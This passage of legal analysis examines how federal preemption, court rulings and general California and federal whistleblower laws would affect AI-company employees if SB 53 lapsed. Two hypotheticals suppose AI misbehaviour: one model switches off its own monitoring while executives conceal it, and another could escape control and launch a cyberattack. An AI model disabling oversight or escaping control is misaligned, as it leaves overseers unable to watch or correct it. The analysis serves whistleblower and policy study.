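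Whether pending lawsuits can continue under a new federal statute depends on its wording, as two statutes from 2005 show. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. It required courts to dismiss covered suits that were already pending. The Graves Amendment bars holding car rental companies liable for their customers' accidents merely because they own the cars. It applies to lawsuits filed on or after the day it became law, even if the accident happened earlier, so suits already filed could continue.

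The table applies similar wording to the engineer and to a colleague whom the company also fired in February but who has not sued by June. It assumes that the new statute covers retaliation claims, though the current bills probably do not.

| Federal wording | Engineer who sued in March | Colleague who has not sued |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss pending suits | Her case ends | Cannot sue |
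| The bar applies to suits filed after enactment | Her case continues | Cannot sue |
| The bar applies only to conduct after enactment | Her case continues | Can still sue |
| "No State may enforce," with no mention of past conduct | Her claim for damages probably continues | Can probably still sue for damages |

The first three results follow from the words of the statute, but the fourth is a prediction. The fourth is also a reason a fired employee may not want to wait to bring a claim. A California worker normally has three years to bring a claim like this, but a statute worded like the Graves Amendment would cut that time short without warning.

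The engineer could not stop Congress from ending her case by arguing that her claim was already her property. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009). Victims of a 1999 shooting spree in the Los Angeles area and their relatives had sued gun companies under California law, and the court had allowed part of the case to proceed before Congress passed the 2005 gun law. The court then held that the new law ended the claims against Glock and a licensed distributor, because a legal claim does not become protected property until there is a final judgment that nobody can appeal.

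### What "no State may enforce" would mean for a pending case

Several proposals would bar states from enforcing certain AI laws but don't mention pending lawsuits. The company's best argument would be that applying such a ban in June is not retroactive, because the ban would regulate what California does from then on. Under this argument, a state court that awards damages in September 2027 is enforcing state law at that time.

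The company could cite *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964). South Carolina and Arkansas had convicted Black protesters of trespass for refusing to leave segregated lunch counters. While their appeals were pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave people a right to be served. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions by five votes to four, even though the protests preceded the act.

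*Hamm* would help the company more against a penalty claim by the state than against the engineer's retaliation claim. The Court relied on a rule that ends criminal prosecutions when the government no longer considers the conduct a crime. A federal ban on state AI rules would not imply that Congress approved of firing people who report danger. The engineer is also asking for compensation for her own loss, not punishment.

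She also has a better precedent in *Scott v. Boos* (2000). In 1995 Congress stopped people from using most securities fraud as the basis for a claim under the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages, but it did not specify whether the change covered earlier fraud. The Ninth Circuit held that the change did not apply to past conduct, because that would take away rights the plaintiffs already had. The engineer could make the same argument about a dismissal four months before the ban.

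Her requests for future relief would be weaker. Stevens explained in *Landgraf* that courts usually apply new law when deciding whether to issue an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct. If a judge had ordered the company in March to keep paying her until trial, the company could ask the judge in June to cancel that order. She might then win damages for the firing but lose any chance of reinstatement under SB 53.

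If the federal ban had an end date, a judge might also pause a whistleblower's retaliation case until it expired instead of dismissing it. That would preserve her claim, but a three-year wait could leave her without income while witnesses changed jobs and forgot details.

A repeal by California could hurt an employee with a pending retaliation case more than a vague federal ban would. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court held that repealing a statute generally ends pending cases that rest solely on it, unless the Legislature saves them or the plaintiff's rights have become final. If legislators repealed SB 53 to satisfy the federal government, they would need to include a saving clause to protect employees who had already sued.

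### Why a court ruling reaches further back

A court that strikes down SB 53 decides, in principle, that the Constitution or federal law had always overridden the statute. The Supreme Court held in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply the same rule in every open case, including cases about earlier events. The presumption in *Landgraf* protects people from the retroactive effect of new statutes, so it would not help the engineer.

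*Reynoldsville Casket v. Hyde* (1995) is a close parallel to retaliation cases already begun under SB 53. Carol Hyde was in a car accident in Ohio with a truck owned by a Pennsylvania company. She sued more than three years later. The normal deadline was two years, but an Ohio statute paused it for suits against companies from other states. The Supreme Court then struck down that statute in a different case for burdening interstate commerce. Although Hyde had relied on the statute while it was in force, the Court held that her suit was too late.

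If the U.S. Supreme Court struck down SB 53's ban on retaliation in June, the engineer's claim under that ban would fail, even though the ban was in effect when the company fired her. She might still have a claim under California's other laws. A lower federal court's decision would do less damage to her SB 53 claim because it would not bind California judges.

A judgment that is already final would normally stand. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to reopen a final judgment that rested on a statute it had since declared invalid. An engineer who collected damages before June would almost certainly keep the money. The same is true of an engineer who settled, because the company's promise to pay is a contract that does not depend on SB 53 remaining valid.

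### Whether a reasonable belief still counts

A court would more likely strike down some or all of the transparency chapter and leave the whistleblower chapter in force. The engineer's warning about danger would still be protected, so the dispute would be over her allegation that tests were misstated.

The company would argue that it could not have violated the transparency chapter if the chapter was invalid. The engineer would answer that she needed only reasonable cause to believe the company had violated it. Her belief was reasonable when she acted, because in November 2026 the chapter was in force and no court had questioned it.

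California courts have long protected employees who turn out to be wrong. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), where an inspector complained that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts, the California Supreme Court wrote that an employee needs only a reasonably based suspicion of a legal violation, not proof of one. In *Miller v. Department of Corrections* (2005), it explained that an employee who complains about discrimination can sue over retaliation even if a court later decides that discrimination law did not forbid the conduct. *Miller* is especially useful to the engineer because it covers mistakes about the law as well as mistakes about the facts.

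The company's best reply is based on *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007). A teacher had complained that a football coach recommended a weight-gain product to a student, and a jury found that the school district had let the teacher go for complaining. A state appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because no law barred the coach's advice. The company would argue that the same reasoning applies to an employee who reports a violation of an invalid law, because no valid law barred the reported conduct.

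The engineer has the better argument. She could name a statute that every developer was supposed to obey at the time, whereas the teacher in *Carter* could not identify a law that the coach had broken. If she were protected only when the statute survived every later challenge, employees would have to predict constitutional litigation before they reported anything, which would defeat the purpose of protecting reasonable mistakes. But this is an inference from cases about ordinary legal errors, and neither *Green* nor *Miller* involved a statute that a court later struck down.

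The date of the report would matter a great deal. If the Supreme Court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments and an engineer then contacted the Attorney General in August 2027, she would have trouble proving that she still believed the company had to publish them.

If Congress displaced the transparency chapter by statute, her position would be stronger. The company would then have violated a valid state law in 2026, and a statute that took effect in June 2027 would not change that fact unless Congress made it retroactive.

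### What becomes of a gag clause

Suppose the engineer also signed an employment contract in April 2026 that barred her from discussing safety with any government official. SB 53 forbids contracts that block insider reports and contracts that prevent disclosures protected by California's general whistleblower statute. The company therefore could not have enforced the clause against her November report or won damages from her for making it.

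If Congress then displaced the whistleblower chapter too, the company might claim that the clause had become enforceable again. Courts generally judge whether a contract is legal by the law in force when the parties signed it, so a clause that was void in April 2026 should stay void. The rule has exceptions. In *Ewell v. Daggs* (1883), the Supreme Court let a lender collect on a loan with illegally high interest after Texas had repealed the limit. The Court treated the limit as a defense that the state had given borrowers and could take away.

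A judge might distinguish *Ewell* because limits on interest mainly protect the borrower who signed the contract, while a ban on gag clauses protects the public from dangers it would otherwise never hear about. Even if the gag clause became enforceable again, it should apply only to the engineer's disclosures after June. Making her pay for a report that was lawful in November 2026 would impose new liability for past conduct, so the presumption against retroactive statutes would protect her.

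A court ruling would leave her more exposed. If the Supreme Court struck down the ban on gag clauses, the company could argue that SB 53 had never voided its clause and sue her for breaking it in November. She could respond that the clause also violated California's general whistleblower statute, at least for the allegation about misstated tests, and that courts refuse to enforce promises to hide serious danger from the authorities. The company could avoid this dispute with current employees by having them sign new agreements, so the colleagues who stayed are more likely than she is to face an enforceable gag clause if SB 53 falls.

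## What protection an AI employee keeps without the California law

Without SB 53, California's general employment rules and several federal statutes would still protect AI employees who report that someone has broken the law, in some respects better than SB 53 does. The serious gap would be in protection for employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law.

### California's general whistleblower statute

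Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. It protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is a government agency, so an engineer could report a violation there, which SB 53 does not provide for.

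Section 1102.5 also protects people whom SB 53 does not mention. An employer may not punish someone it suspects of planning a report, or someone who refuses to take part in a violation. It also may not retaliate against a whistleblower's relatives when the report concerns a violation. LawAI criticized SB 53 for leaving out family members, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

An employee who wins under § 1102.5 can get reinstatement, lost pay, damages for emotional distress, attorney's fees and sometimes punitive damages, according to the legal guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. The civil penalty of up to $10,000 also goes to the employee. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53, and the California Supreme Court confirmed it in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022).

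The guide adds that the law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report. That presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, not section 1102.5, so an employee who wanted to use it would probably have to sue under both sections.

Even without SB 53, employees who report violations would also keep its rules on temporary court orders, because the Legislature copied them from the general statute, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows. The rule that an appeal does not suspend an order comes from *CA SB306*, a California Legislature bill from the 2017–2018 session.

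One weakness of the general statute is that, unlike SB 53, it does not mention contracts. It bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports. A court would probably treat a standard confidentiality agreement as a policy, but a company could argue that an agreement it negotiated with one person is not one.

The other weakness is that Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such exception. If an engineer sends unpublished test results to the Attorney General, the company could therefore raise a defense under Section 1102.5 that it could not raise under SB 53.

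### The hotline and the claim for wrongful dismissal

The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline predates SB 53 and would remain open without it. According to FindLaw, anyone may call to report a suspected violation of a statute or rule, or a company's breach of its fiduciary duty, meaning its legal duty to act in the interests of shareholders, investors or employees.

The statute that created the hotline gives callers no right to sue over retaliation. An employee who calls about a breach of fiduciary duty may have no protection under section 1102.5 unless the breach also violates a statute or regulation. Without SB 53, the hotline statute would no longer clearly cover a warning of danger that involves no violation, although the office could still listen to one.

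A fired employee may also be able to sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. The California Supreme Court recognized this claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), where Gordon Tameny said that the oil company had fired him because he would not help it fix gasoline prices. The employee has two years to sue and can recover damages, including punitive damages in serious cases.

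The claim does not depend on a whistleblower statute, but the court later required employees to base the public policy on a constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A general public interest in avoiding catastrophes is therefore not enough to protect an employee who warns about dangerous AI. An engineer might cite California's criminal laws on weapons of mass destruction, but would have to explain how firing someone over a cautious internal warning undermines those laws.

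### What SB 53 adds

Without SB 53, a covered employee would lose protection for warning of a danger that breaks no law. The employee would also lose the anonymous internal reporting process, with its monthly updates, and the express ban on contracts that stop employees from reporting. Developers' disclosure duties under the law would end too, so the employee could no longer report a breach of them.

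The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would still require the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. Employers in California must also display a notice of whistleblower rights. The California Department of Industrial Relations' version of the notice includes a hotline, but the department describes it as a place to report violations.

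### Which AI companies securities law covers

Federal securities law protects employees who report that a company has misled investors. How much it protects them depends partly on whether the company is publicly traded.

Anthropic was due to begin trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News (*Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Revell (*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026) reported the debut. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been public since 2004.

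OpenAI is the main exception. It filed confidential paperwork for a public offering in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August, its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). On November 19, an analyst was still advising it to wait until 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027*, 2026), and there is no sign that it had listed by early December.

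The whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file regular reports with it. A confidential draft filing doesn't meet either condition. An engineer at Anthropic therefore has a federal claim that someone in the same job at OpenAI probably lacks.

### What the securities laws protect

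Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is shareholder, mail, wire or bank fraud by the company, or a violation of an SEC rule. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company who supervises the employee or has the power to investigate. The law does not cover reports to state officials, so an engineer who contacts only California's Attorney General would need state law for protection.

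The employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs, but not punitive damages. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court made these cases easier to win by holding unanimously that an employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

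The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives stronger remedies, but only to employees who have reported suspected violations to the SEC. They can sue directly in federal court and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of an executive who had told only his managers before the company fired him. The statute also covers private companies, because securities fraud laws apply when they sell shares.

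Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward.

An SEC rule bars anyone from impeding someone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate similar agreements at OpenAI. The rule does not let employees sue, so enforcement depends on the SEC's willingness to act.

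### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

A 2016 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This includes state officials, so an engineer could use the immunity for a report to California's Attorney General.

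The immunity is a defense against liability and does not bar an employer from firing the engineer. It also does not clearly block a claim that the engineer broke a confidentiality contract, because it mentions only trade secret law. It could still help with the trade secret exception in section 1102.5, since an engineer could argue that a disclosure federal law expressly permits does not violate the confidentiality of a trade secret. That argument is sensible, but a California court might disagree.

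The table compares the main protections that would remain.

| Protection | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected violation of a statute or rule | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, damages, fees and up to $10,000 |
| Attorney General's hotline | Anyone | A suspected violation or breach of fiduciary duty | The Attorney General | None, but the first review is confidential |
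| Dismissal against public policy | Fired employees | A matter tied to an established public policy | Depends on the policy | Damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and some of their contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a superior or an internal investigator | Reinstatement, back pay and costs |
| Dodd-Frank | Employees of public or private companies | A suspected securities violation | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay and costs |
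| SEC rule on gag agreements | Any individual | A possible securities violation | The SEC | The SEC can penalize the company |
| Trade secret immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence | A defense against trade secret claims |

### A hidden incident that misleads investors

Suppose SB 53 is no longer in force, and a public company tells investors that its monitoring has never failed. An engineer then learns that a model switched the monitoring off for two days and that executives decided to keep this secret.

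The engineer would still be well protected. Misleading investors can violate federal securities law, so Sarbanes-Oxley would cover a report to a manager or the SEC, and section 1102.5 would cover a report to California's Attorney General. If the company fired the engineer after a report to the SEC, Dodd-Frank would allow double back pay.

Without the company's statement to investors about its monitoring, the engineer would have a weaker basis for suspecting fraud. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. The incident would also have to matter to a reasonable investor, and a brief failure that hurt nobody might not.

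The same engineer probably could not use Sarbanes-Oxley at OpenAI. Section 1102.5 would still apply, and so would Dodd-Frank if the engineer told the SEC that the company had misled people who bought its shares privately. An engineer who raised the matter only with a manager would have to rely on state law.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose a company uses a new model to run much of its own research. A safety engineer finds evidence that the model could escape control and carry out a cyberattack costing billions of dollars. The company has reviewed the evidence, disagrees with the engineer, and has made no misleading statement to anyone.

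SB 53 would let the engineer warn the Attorney General and sue over retaliation. Without it, none of the protections in the table would clearly apply. Section 1102.5 and the trade secret immunity both require a suspected violation of law, and the securities laws concern fraud. Employment in California is generally at will, so the company could probably fire the engineer even for warning a manager. It could also sue the engineer over any trade secrets in a report to the state.

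A lawyer would look for a legal violation connected to the danger. If the company had published a promise never to use a model without human monitoring, the engineer could report a deceptive business practice. If the model controlled laboratory equipment that might injure staff, Labor Code section 6310 would protect a complaint about unsafe working conditions. But these arguments depend on facts that have little to do with how dangerous the model is. If the engineer worked in New York, that state's existing labor law would protect the warning itself.

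This gap also affects employees who are unsure whether a law applies. They need reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and an engineer with only test results may not know what the company told investors or regulators.

### A contractor who sees either one

Contractors would lose less than employees if SB 53 is preempted, because the California Legislature removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it. Their protection under the other laws depends on who employs them.

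A tester who works for an outside evaluation company is an employee of that company and can use section 1102.5 against it. The statute also counts some "client employers" as employers, as Legalfina's *Section § 1101* shows. Client employers are businesses that use workers supplied by a labor contractor for their ordinary work, so an hourly tester from a staffing agency might be able to sue the AI developer too. The definition excludes many salaried professionals.

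A freelancer has a harder case. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Someone who tests one developer's models all year could use that presumption, but a consultant with several clients would probably remain outside section 1102.5. National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warned developers that California defines employees and joint employers broadly, and suggested that they review their contracts with service providers.

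Federal law offers more protection if the contractor discovers the hidden incident. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), a case about firms that managed mutual funds, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors. A court might limit that ruling to contractors whose work closely relates to what investors are told. The SEC's rule on gag agreements, its whistleblower awards and the trade secret immunity cover individuals whether or not they are employees. It is also a federal crime to damage anyone's livelihood in retaliation for giving federal law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense, but only prosecutors can enforce that law.

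If the contractor discovers the dangerous internal use instead, almost no legal protection applies. The developer could end the contract, and even today the contractor would have no claim under SB 53 unless a court treated them as an employee.

### Why these laws are harder to preempt

Preemption does not affect the federal protections in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, because the Supremacy Clause lets federal law override only state law. Congress would have to amend those statutes to remove the protections.

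California's general laws are also safer from preemption than SB 53. Proposals to stop states from regulating AI usually would preserve laws that apply to every industry, as the White House framework, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act all do. A court would also have difficulty finding that such a law singles out AI.

The House moratorium of 2025 had an exception for criminal penalties that might have allowed Section 1102.5 to survive. Violating the section is a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $5,000 for a corporation. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is separate and has no criminal penalty.

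A general law can still be preempted in a particular case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that even ordinary negligence law imposed a forbidden state "requirement" on a medical device that federal regulators had approved. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to section 1102.5 in *Ventress*, the case of the flight engineer. Detailed federal standards for testing AI models would let developers make the same argument.

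That argument would not help a company that fired an engineer for reporting that executives had falsified the results they sent to federal inspectors. A jury could decide the case without interpreting any testing standard, and firing the engineer would not help the company comply with one.

Congress could also displace general employment law by addressing dismissal directly. The National Bank Act lets national banks dismiss their officers "at pleasure," and in *Mackey v. Pioneer National Bank* (1989) the Ninth Circuit held that this wording barred an officer's state claims over his firing. None of the current AI bills gives developers a similar power.

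### Whether legal uncertainty keeps people silent

People at AI companies have said that the gap in general whistleblower law discourages employees from speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. The letter shows that some insiders feared retaliation, but its signers are not a representative sample of AI employees.

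Research on other industries supports the fear. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person was reportedly fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

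A study of workplace safety gives better evidence about cause and effect. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, found that workers filed more safety complaints with regulators when states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This suggests that people consider how much they could lose to retaliation before they speak. The result may not apply fully to AI engineers, who can find new jobs more easily than most workers but may stand to lose valuable shares.

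Neither study measures the effect of uncertainty about whether a protective law will survive. LawAI predicted that SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk would discourage reports, but offered no data. A lawsuit against the whistleblower chapter could add to that hesitation even if it failed, because an engineer would have to decide whether to report while the case was pending. The effect should be smaller for someone who has evidence of fraud and can rely on section 1102.5. The Attorney General's yearly summaries will not show how large the effect is, because they cannot include employees who decided not to report.
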